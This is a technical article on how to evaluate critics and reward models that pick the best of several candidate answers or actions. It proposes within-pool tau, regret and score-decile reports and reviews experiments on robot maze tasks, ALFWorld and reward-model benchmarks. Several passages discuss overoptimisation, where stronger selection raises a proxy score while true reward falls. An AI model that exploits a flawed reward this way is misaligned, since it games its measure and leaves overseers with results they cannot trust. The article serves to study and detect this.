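| Pool size | Average true value of the pick | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 79% |
| 64 | 0.52 | 5% |
| 256 | 0.08 | −84% |

As the number of candidates increases from 4 to 10, the picks improve but recovery falls, because the best available candidate improves faster than the pick. A plot should therefore show the value of the pick as well as recovery. A reader who saw only recovery would think it best to stop at four candidates, when nine or ten give better results.

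### A minimum report

Landesberg suggests four figures for a short report: the correlation over all prompts and answers, the correlation within prompts, recovery and top-1 accuracy. The first of these has little to do with choosing among answers to the same prompt, and none of the four shows where in the ranking a critic fails. For argmax selection, a more useful minimum would be:

- tau within pools, or Somers' D if scores or labels repeat
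- the share of pairs with tied scores, and the share of pools with a tie for the top score
- regret at the pool size that the system will use, with a confidence interval and the regret of a random pick for comparison
- average true value by score decile

For the last item, the tester sorts the candidates for each query by score, divides them into ten equal groups and averages the true values in each group over all queries. Sorting all queries together would again confuse good answers with easy questions. If each query has only four candidates, the tester can use the four ranks instead of ten groups. The averages should rise steadily towards the top. Labelling a random sample from each group is enough, except at the top, where the tester should label every pick.

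The top decile needs a closer look because it is much wider than the region that argmax selection uses. In a pool of 64, the pick is the top 1.6%. Here is the report for the critic with 1% false positives and pools of 64:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tau within pools | 0.96 |
| Tied scores | None |
| Regret | 0.47 (random pick: 0.49) |
| True value, third-highest decile | 0.76 |
| True value, second-highest decile | 0.86 |
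| True value, top decile | 0.86 |
| True value, top 1% | 0.00 |

The top decile is no better than the one below it because a tenth of its candidates are worthless. This is the only sign of a problem in the deciles, and with noisy labels it would be easy to miss without the regret figure and the separate line for the top 1%.

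## Experiments that measured both the ranking and the pick

Trained critics make messier errors than the invented critics that the last two sections mostly relied on. A few experiments have measured both how well trained critics order candidates and how good their picks are, and the results seem to conflict. In one study, a critic that ordered more than 60% of pairs correctly made worse picks than a random draw. In another, a critic that ordered only 57% correctly raised a game-playing program's success rate by 13.5 percentage points.

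### Recognising goals and ranking actions

Singh tested four critics, using recordings of simulated robots moving around as training data. Three of the critics learn by contrastive training. They get a state and an action from one recording, together with a goal, and learn to tell whether the goal comes from later in the same recording or from somewhere else. In the raw contrastive critic, one neural network turns the state and action into a vector of 512 numbers, another turns the goal into a second vector, and the score is their dot product. The cosine critic divides this dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so its score always lies between −1 and 1. The hybrid critic adds some value training but still picks by the cosine score. The fourth critic learns only to predict future reward.

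Contrastive training compares goals for one action, while argmax selection compares actions for one goal. An ideal contrastive critic would still do both correctly. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s, with later arrivals counting for less, and let p(g) be how often g appears among the unrelated goals. By Bayes' rule, the odds that g really belongs to the recording are proportional to p(g | s, a) / p(g), so the best possible score is

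score = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + constant

When the state and goal are fixed, only the first term depends on the action. The ideal critic therefore ranks actions by how likely they are to lead to the goal, and how soon. This ranking assumes that the robot keeps behaving as it did in the recordings. It also doesn't apply to the cosine critic, because that critic's limited score can't generally match the formula.

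A trained critic can recognise goals almost perfectly and still rank actions badly. Suppose a direct move makes a goal 200 times as likely as it is among unrelated goals, and a detour makes it 100 times as likely. With a constant of zero, the ideal scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 5.3 and 4.6. A critic that scored the direct move 4 and the detour 5 would still recognise the goal in both cases, because unrelated goals score far lower, but it would pick the detour.

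Singh measured goal recognition on eight tasks from OGBench, a public set of simulated robot problems. The raw and cosine critics separated real future goals from random ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. The value-trained critic reached only 0.89 on PointMaze, where a point moves through a maze. With harder unrelated goals, taken from other recordings that passed close to the same state, its AUC fell to 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.67 for the raw critic. The value-trained critic was still by far the best at ranking actions.

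For each task, Singh also took 3,000 recorded moves, each paired with a goal that the robot reached d steps later, and computed tau-b between the scores and 0.99^d.

| Critic | PointMaze | AntMaze | HumanoidMaze | AntSoccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-trained | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Raw contrastive | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Hybrid | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Cosine | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

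These taus pool moves that each have their own state and goal, so they are weak evidence about picks. Even an ideal contrastive critic could do badly on them, because its score includes −log p(g), which is high for any rarely visited goal, however far away it is.

### Picks worse than chance

The task whose true values are known exactly, moving a point on a plane towards a goal, is a more direct test. The recorded moves were at most 0.40 long. Singh drew pools of 256 candidate moves from a wider distribution, so 71% of the candidates were longer than any recorded move, but the ideal move was always well within the recorded range. The table gives averages over five training runs.

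| Critic | Regret | Regret divided by that of a random pick | Picks longer than any recorded move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-trained | 0.078 | 0.14 | 1% |
| Random pick | 0.570 | 1.00 | 71% |
| Cosine | 0.644 | 1.13 | 60% |
| Hybrid | 0.856 | 1.50 | 78% |
| Raw contrastive | 0.978 | 1.72 | 94% |

The cosine critic's results varied too much between training runs to distinguish them from those of a random pick. As the pools grew, each of the three contrastive critics picked candidates with higher scores but lower true values, as the false-positive calculation in an earlier section predicts.

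Singh blames errors in the trained networks, arguing that an ideal contrastive critic would order these candidates correctly, but the training data make that doubtful. Half of the recorded moves pointed straight at the goal but had a random length, and the other half were random moves. The recorded goal was the intended one, whether or not the point reached it. The length of a move therefore carried no information about the distance to the goal, and even an ideal critic couldn't have distinguished a move that lands on the goal from one that overshoots it. The recordings also contain nothing to determine the scores of longer moves. The value-trained critic had an easier task, because its reward was minus the remaining distance, which is what the test measures.

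Singh reports no tau for this problem, but reports both tau and regret for PointMaze, with pools of 64 actions and the three value networks as the reference. Singh trained two extra critics to separate the effect of the training method from that of the network. In the table, a joint network takes the state, action and goal together, while a split network processes the goal separately. The last column is the normalised regret that the normal model predicts from tau, 1 − sin(π × tau / 2).

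| Critic | Network | Tau-b | Normalised regret | Predicted from tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-trained | Joint | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Value-trained | Split | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Raw contrastive | Joint | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Raw contrastive | Split | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | Split | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Cosine | Split | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

Tau ranks the six critics in the same order as regret does, so anyone who chose by tau would have picked the critic with the lowest regret. But tau is a poor guide to how good the critics' picks are, because every critic has a higher regret than the normal model predicts. This suggests that the critics' errors are worse than average near the top of the ranking. Part of the difference could also come from true values that aren't normally distributed, or from variation in tau between queries.

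The cosine critic has a positive tau, but its average pick is worse than a random one. Its performance depends on the distance to the goal. For one training run, Singh reports distant goals separately, with a tau of 0.37 and a normalised regret of 0.79. For nearer goals, the tau was about 0.14 and the normalised regret about 1.39, calculated from the overall averages.

Most of the improvement came from the training method. With a split network, switching from contrastive to value training raised tau from 0.41 to 0.70, while switching to a joint network without changing the training raised it only to 0.46.

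### Checking the reference values first

Singh used the three value networks as a reference only where they passed a reliability gate, with rules fixed before anyone looked at the critics' scores:

1. For each pool, take the average of the three networks' estimates for every candidate, and measure the spread of these averages from the 10th to the 90th percentile.
2. Measure the networks' disagreement as the median standard error of a candidate's average. The pool is usable if the spread is more than twice the disagreement.
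3. Each query has five pools. The query is usable if most of them are.
4. Accept the task if at least 50% of queries, and at least 100, are usable, either overall or within one range of distances to the goal. The networks' rankings must also have an average Spearman correlation of at least 0.70 with one another.

| Task | Highest share of usable queries | Correlation between networks | Accepted? |
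|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 56.0% (distant goals) | 0.88 | Yes |
| AntMaze | 27.2% (medium distance) | 0.55 | No |
| HumanoidMaze | 4.6% (distant goals) | 0.42 | No |

PointMaze qualified only because of its distant goals. Over all distances, 688 of 1,500 queries (46%) were usable, and the main results include all of them. Singh excluded AntSoccer from this test from the start because it had neither a suitable generator nor a usable reference.

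The gate tends to keep pools in which the candidates differ a lot. Singh reports results with and without the gate for only one training run. In that run, including all 1,500 queries raised normalised regret from 0.04 to 0.11 for the value-trained critic and from 0.67 to 0.80 for the raw critic. Regret may have risen because the added candidates are harder to separate or because their reference values are noisier.

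If the networks made independent errors, the correlation rule would be strict, because by the earlier formula for repeated labels, the average of three estimates with a correlation of 0.55 has a reliability of 0.79. But networks trained the same way can share errors.

### When better ordering barely changes the outcome

For each of 102 PointMaze queries, Singh carried out each critic's chosen action in the simulator, which doesn't share the networks' errors, and then let the same policy finish every run. Compared with a random action from the pool, the value-trained critic's choice raised the average return by 0.012, the raw critic's by 0.007 and the hybrid critic's by 0.005. The cosine critic's choice made almost no difference.

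The value-trained critic did better than the cosine and hybrid critics, but Singh couldn't distinguish its return from the raw critic's. The difference was 0.005, with a 95% interval that included zero and had an upper limit of 0.011. Tau was 0.90 for the value-trained critic and 0.41 for the raw critic.

The return is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which helps put the small effects in context. In a run of about 50 steps, arriving one step sooner adds roughly 0.006, so the value-trained critic's gain equals arriving about two steps sooner. Each critic chose only one action in a run of up to 300 steps, and the shared policy could make up for a bad choice. In some of the 102 queries, the candidates may also have been nearly equal.

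In the other two mazes, no critic's picks were distinguishable from random choices. Singh extended the HumanoidMaze test to 408 queries, and the results made an average gain of 0.012 unlikely for any critic. The AntMaze intervals were too wide to rule out a gain of that size.

### A poor ranking that improved the picks

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a critic on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The critic estimates a language model's chance of finishing the task from a given state. At every step, the language model proposed four actions. Gao and colleagues tried each distinct action in a copy of the game, had the critic score the resulting states, and carried out the action that led to the highest score.

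Over 274 games, this raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 56.9% when the most common of the four proposals was chosen and 54.4% with a single proposal. Spotting the final move explains only a little of the gain, since a control that took any action that finished the task at once, and otherwise chose the most common proposal, reached 59.5%.

Gao and colleagues measured the ranking by trying each distinct proposal in randomly chosen states and having the language model continue three times from each result. They kept the 195 pairs of actions whose success counts differed. The critic ordered 57% of these pairs correctly, equivalent to a tau of 0.14. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so this is barely distinguishable from chance.

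Three runs per action are too few to measure a success rate well, which makes the critic look worse than it is. If both actions have a 50% chance of success, their success counts will still differ 69% of the time, and no critic can predict which will be higher. If the true chances are 60% and 50%, the better action has the higher count in only 63% of the pairs that differ, so even a perfect critic would appear wrong in more than a third of them.

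The critic's mistakes were also more common in pairs with similar scores. It ordered 53% of the pairs correctly in the half with the smaller score gaps, and 71% in the quarter with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three runs and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of them correctly. It ordered about 55% of the other 183 pairs correctly.

Mistakes on close pairs do very little harm. Suppose a system chooses between two actions whose chances of success differ by 0.01 in nine decisions out of ten and by 0.50 in the tenth. A critic that orders the close pairs at random and the others correctly will get 55% of pairs right but recover 85% of the possible gain over chance. Singh's cosine critic had a better tau than Gao and colleagues' critic, but its mistakes among the top-scored actions were large enough to make its picks worse than random.

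Twelve pairs are too few to show that this explains the whole improvement. The experiments also differed in ways that favour Gao and colleagues' critic. It chose an action at every step of a game, for up to 40 steps, while Singh's critics chose only once, so its small advantages could add up. It had also learned from games played by the same language model that proposed the candidates, so the candidates resembled its training data.

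### Ranking models instead of answers

Some evidence against rank correlation comes from experiments that ranked something other than candidates for the same query. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and tested how well its statistics predict the results of training chatbots. The benchmark includes 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users, each comparing answers from two of 20 language models.

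Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each score 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the top-scored answer with another one. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely. They collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users on the trained chatbots.

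Frick and colleagues found that the share of individual votes a reward model predicted correctly was the best guide to how much people liked the resulting chatbot. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had almost no correlation with how much people liked it. But they used these two statistics to compare two rankings of 20 language models, one implied by the reward model's preferences and the other by users' votes.

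Ranking language models is a different task from ranking answers to one prompt. A reward model that only recognised the style of the more popular language models could rank all 20 well, but this wouldn't help it choose among 16 answers from the same language model. Averaging also hides mistakes on individual answers, because each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model that produced the most popular chatbot, had a tau of 0.82 across language models but predicted only 67% of individual votes.

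The benchmark also contains a test much closer to the ranking that argmax selection uses. It has 32 answers from one language model to each of 2,555 prompts, all labeled for correctness. On this test, AUC correlated with the training results more consistently than the other statistics. Before computing AUC, Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1. This removes most of the differences between prompts, so their AUC mainly measures the order within prompts. The study therefore gives no reason to reject rank statistics computed on answers to the same prompt.

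Nine reward models are also very few for comparing statistics. With nine points, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their best evaluations, which is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.22 to 0.95. The 0.77 is probably too high, because it is the best result from many statistics and types of prompt.

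### Similar accuracy, different picks

Wen, Lou and colleagues created a larger set of comparisons artificially in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as critics, which gave 90 combinations.

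Their measure of regret divides the gain in true reward from using the critic by the gain from using the true reward, so it measures the share of the gain that the critic recovers. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy on pairs of answers was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. Critics with similar accuracy could still recover quite different shares of the gain.

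Wen and colleagues then looked for a better predictor by using five answers per prompt instead of two.

| Statistic | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau, five answers | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's rho, five answers | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Best-of-five result | 0.666 | 0.670 |
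| Chatterjee's xi, five answers | 0.677 | 0.688 |

Chatterjee's xi is a newer coefficient that measures how closely one list is a function of the other, whether rising or falling. With five answers, the statistics differ by about as much as the random variation that Wen and colleagues report, so the table gives no reason to prefer one to another. The evidence for using more answers per prompt is a little stronger. When the total number of answers was fixed, using more answers per prompt and fewer prompts generally gave better predictions. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators had to make, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N selection, but the added benefit shrank quickly, and they made little difference for PPO.

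Wen and colleagues also advise testing on the kinds of prompts that the system will receive and checking for overoptimisation, where stronger selection raises the score but not the true reward. They compared their results with a model in which each score is the true reward plus independent normal noise. They solved its equation numerically, but the angle argument in an earlier section gives a simple formula:

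share of a score increase that is real = cos²(π × accuracy)

With 75% of pairs in the right order, half of any increase in score is real. Some measured results were far from the model's curve. With one reward model as the true reward, stronger selection did almost no harm, but with another, it eventually lowered the true reward for nearly every critic. These critics had similar accuracies, so other kinds of error must have contributed.

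All ten reward models came from the same starting network and differed mainly in the share of flipped labels. Reward models from different developers probably differ more in the kinds of errors they make.

### Which answers to compare

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They plotted reward against the strength of selection, with up to 1,024 candidates. They measured overoptimisation as the area between the tested model's curve and the true reward's curve, divided by the area under the true reward's curve. This measure is zero if the two curves coincide.

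They then tried 16 ways of choosing right and wrong answers for a test that needs less computation. The table gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimisation that each test explains, for seven of these designs and two generators.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | What counts as success | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | Right order | 0.03 | 0.01 |
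| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an early GPT-4 | Right order | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Right order | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Right answer above all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Share of pairs in order | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Right answers above all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
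| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of pairs in order | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The design in the top row resembles the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. This design predicts almost nothing, probably because the two answers differ in too many other ways. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while the GPT-4 answers were much longer, so a reward model could rank a pair correctly or incorrectly because of length alone.

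The within-pool AUC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that are ranked in the correct order. In all four comparisons, it predicted overoptimisation less well than a stricter test, which requires a right answer to beat every wrong one. This fits the argument for giving more weight to the top of the ranking, since a single overrated wrong answer is enough to fail the stricter test. With only 14 reward models, though, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

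How well a reward model picks the one right answer out of a few can also predict how well it picks from larger pools. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly on finding the one right answer among four. They then had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on the two tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

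Such a high correlation depends partly on how much the reward models differ. Malik and colleagues included weak and strong ones, while Frick and colleagues chose only popular ones that did well on RewardBench. If the same linear relationship held for a group whose benchmark scores varied only a quarter as much, the correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.40. A benchmark that is good at identifying weak reward models can therefore be a poor way to choose among strong ones.

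*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks have. It compares whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show which statistic to compute on a given set of answers. Landesberg's 2026 study comes closer to testing that, but its five judges are too few to show which statistic is better.

### Selection and training

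Benchmarks that predict best-of-N results can still fail to predict training results. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots.

The reward model's base model and training prompts made a larger difference. PPO results dropped sharply when developers had built the reward model from a different language model than the chatbot, or had trained it on different prompts from those used in PPO, even if its benchmark score was high. Best-of-N results still followed the benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast with other benchmarks. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model, instead of using that reward model as it is.

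Training can move the generator towards answers that the reward model has never ranked. The size of the gaps between scores also matters, as the earlier results on reward variance showed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticises ranking accuracy for counting every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although errors differ in how they affect training.

A critic that improves picks can also be useful for training. Gao and colleagues collected 500 new games and trained the language model to prefer the actions that their critic favoured, with a second network predicting the result of each action. When the trained model played without the critic, its success rate was 65.3%, up from 57.1% before training. Training on the model's own most common choice in the same games left the rate at 56.9%. The critic agreed with that choice at only 44% of the decisions, so most of its preferences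 gave the model information that its most common choice did not.
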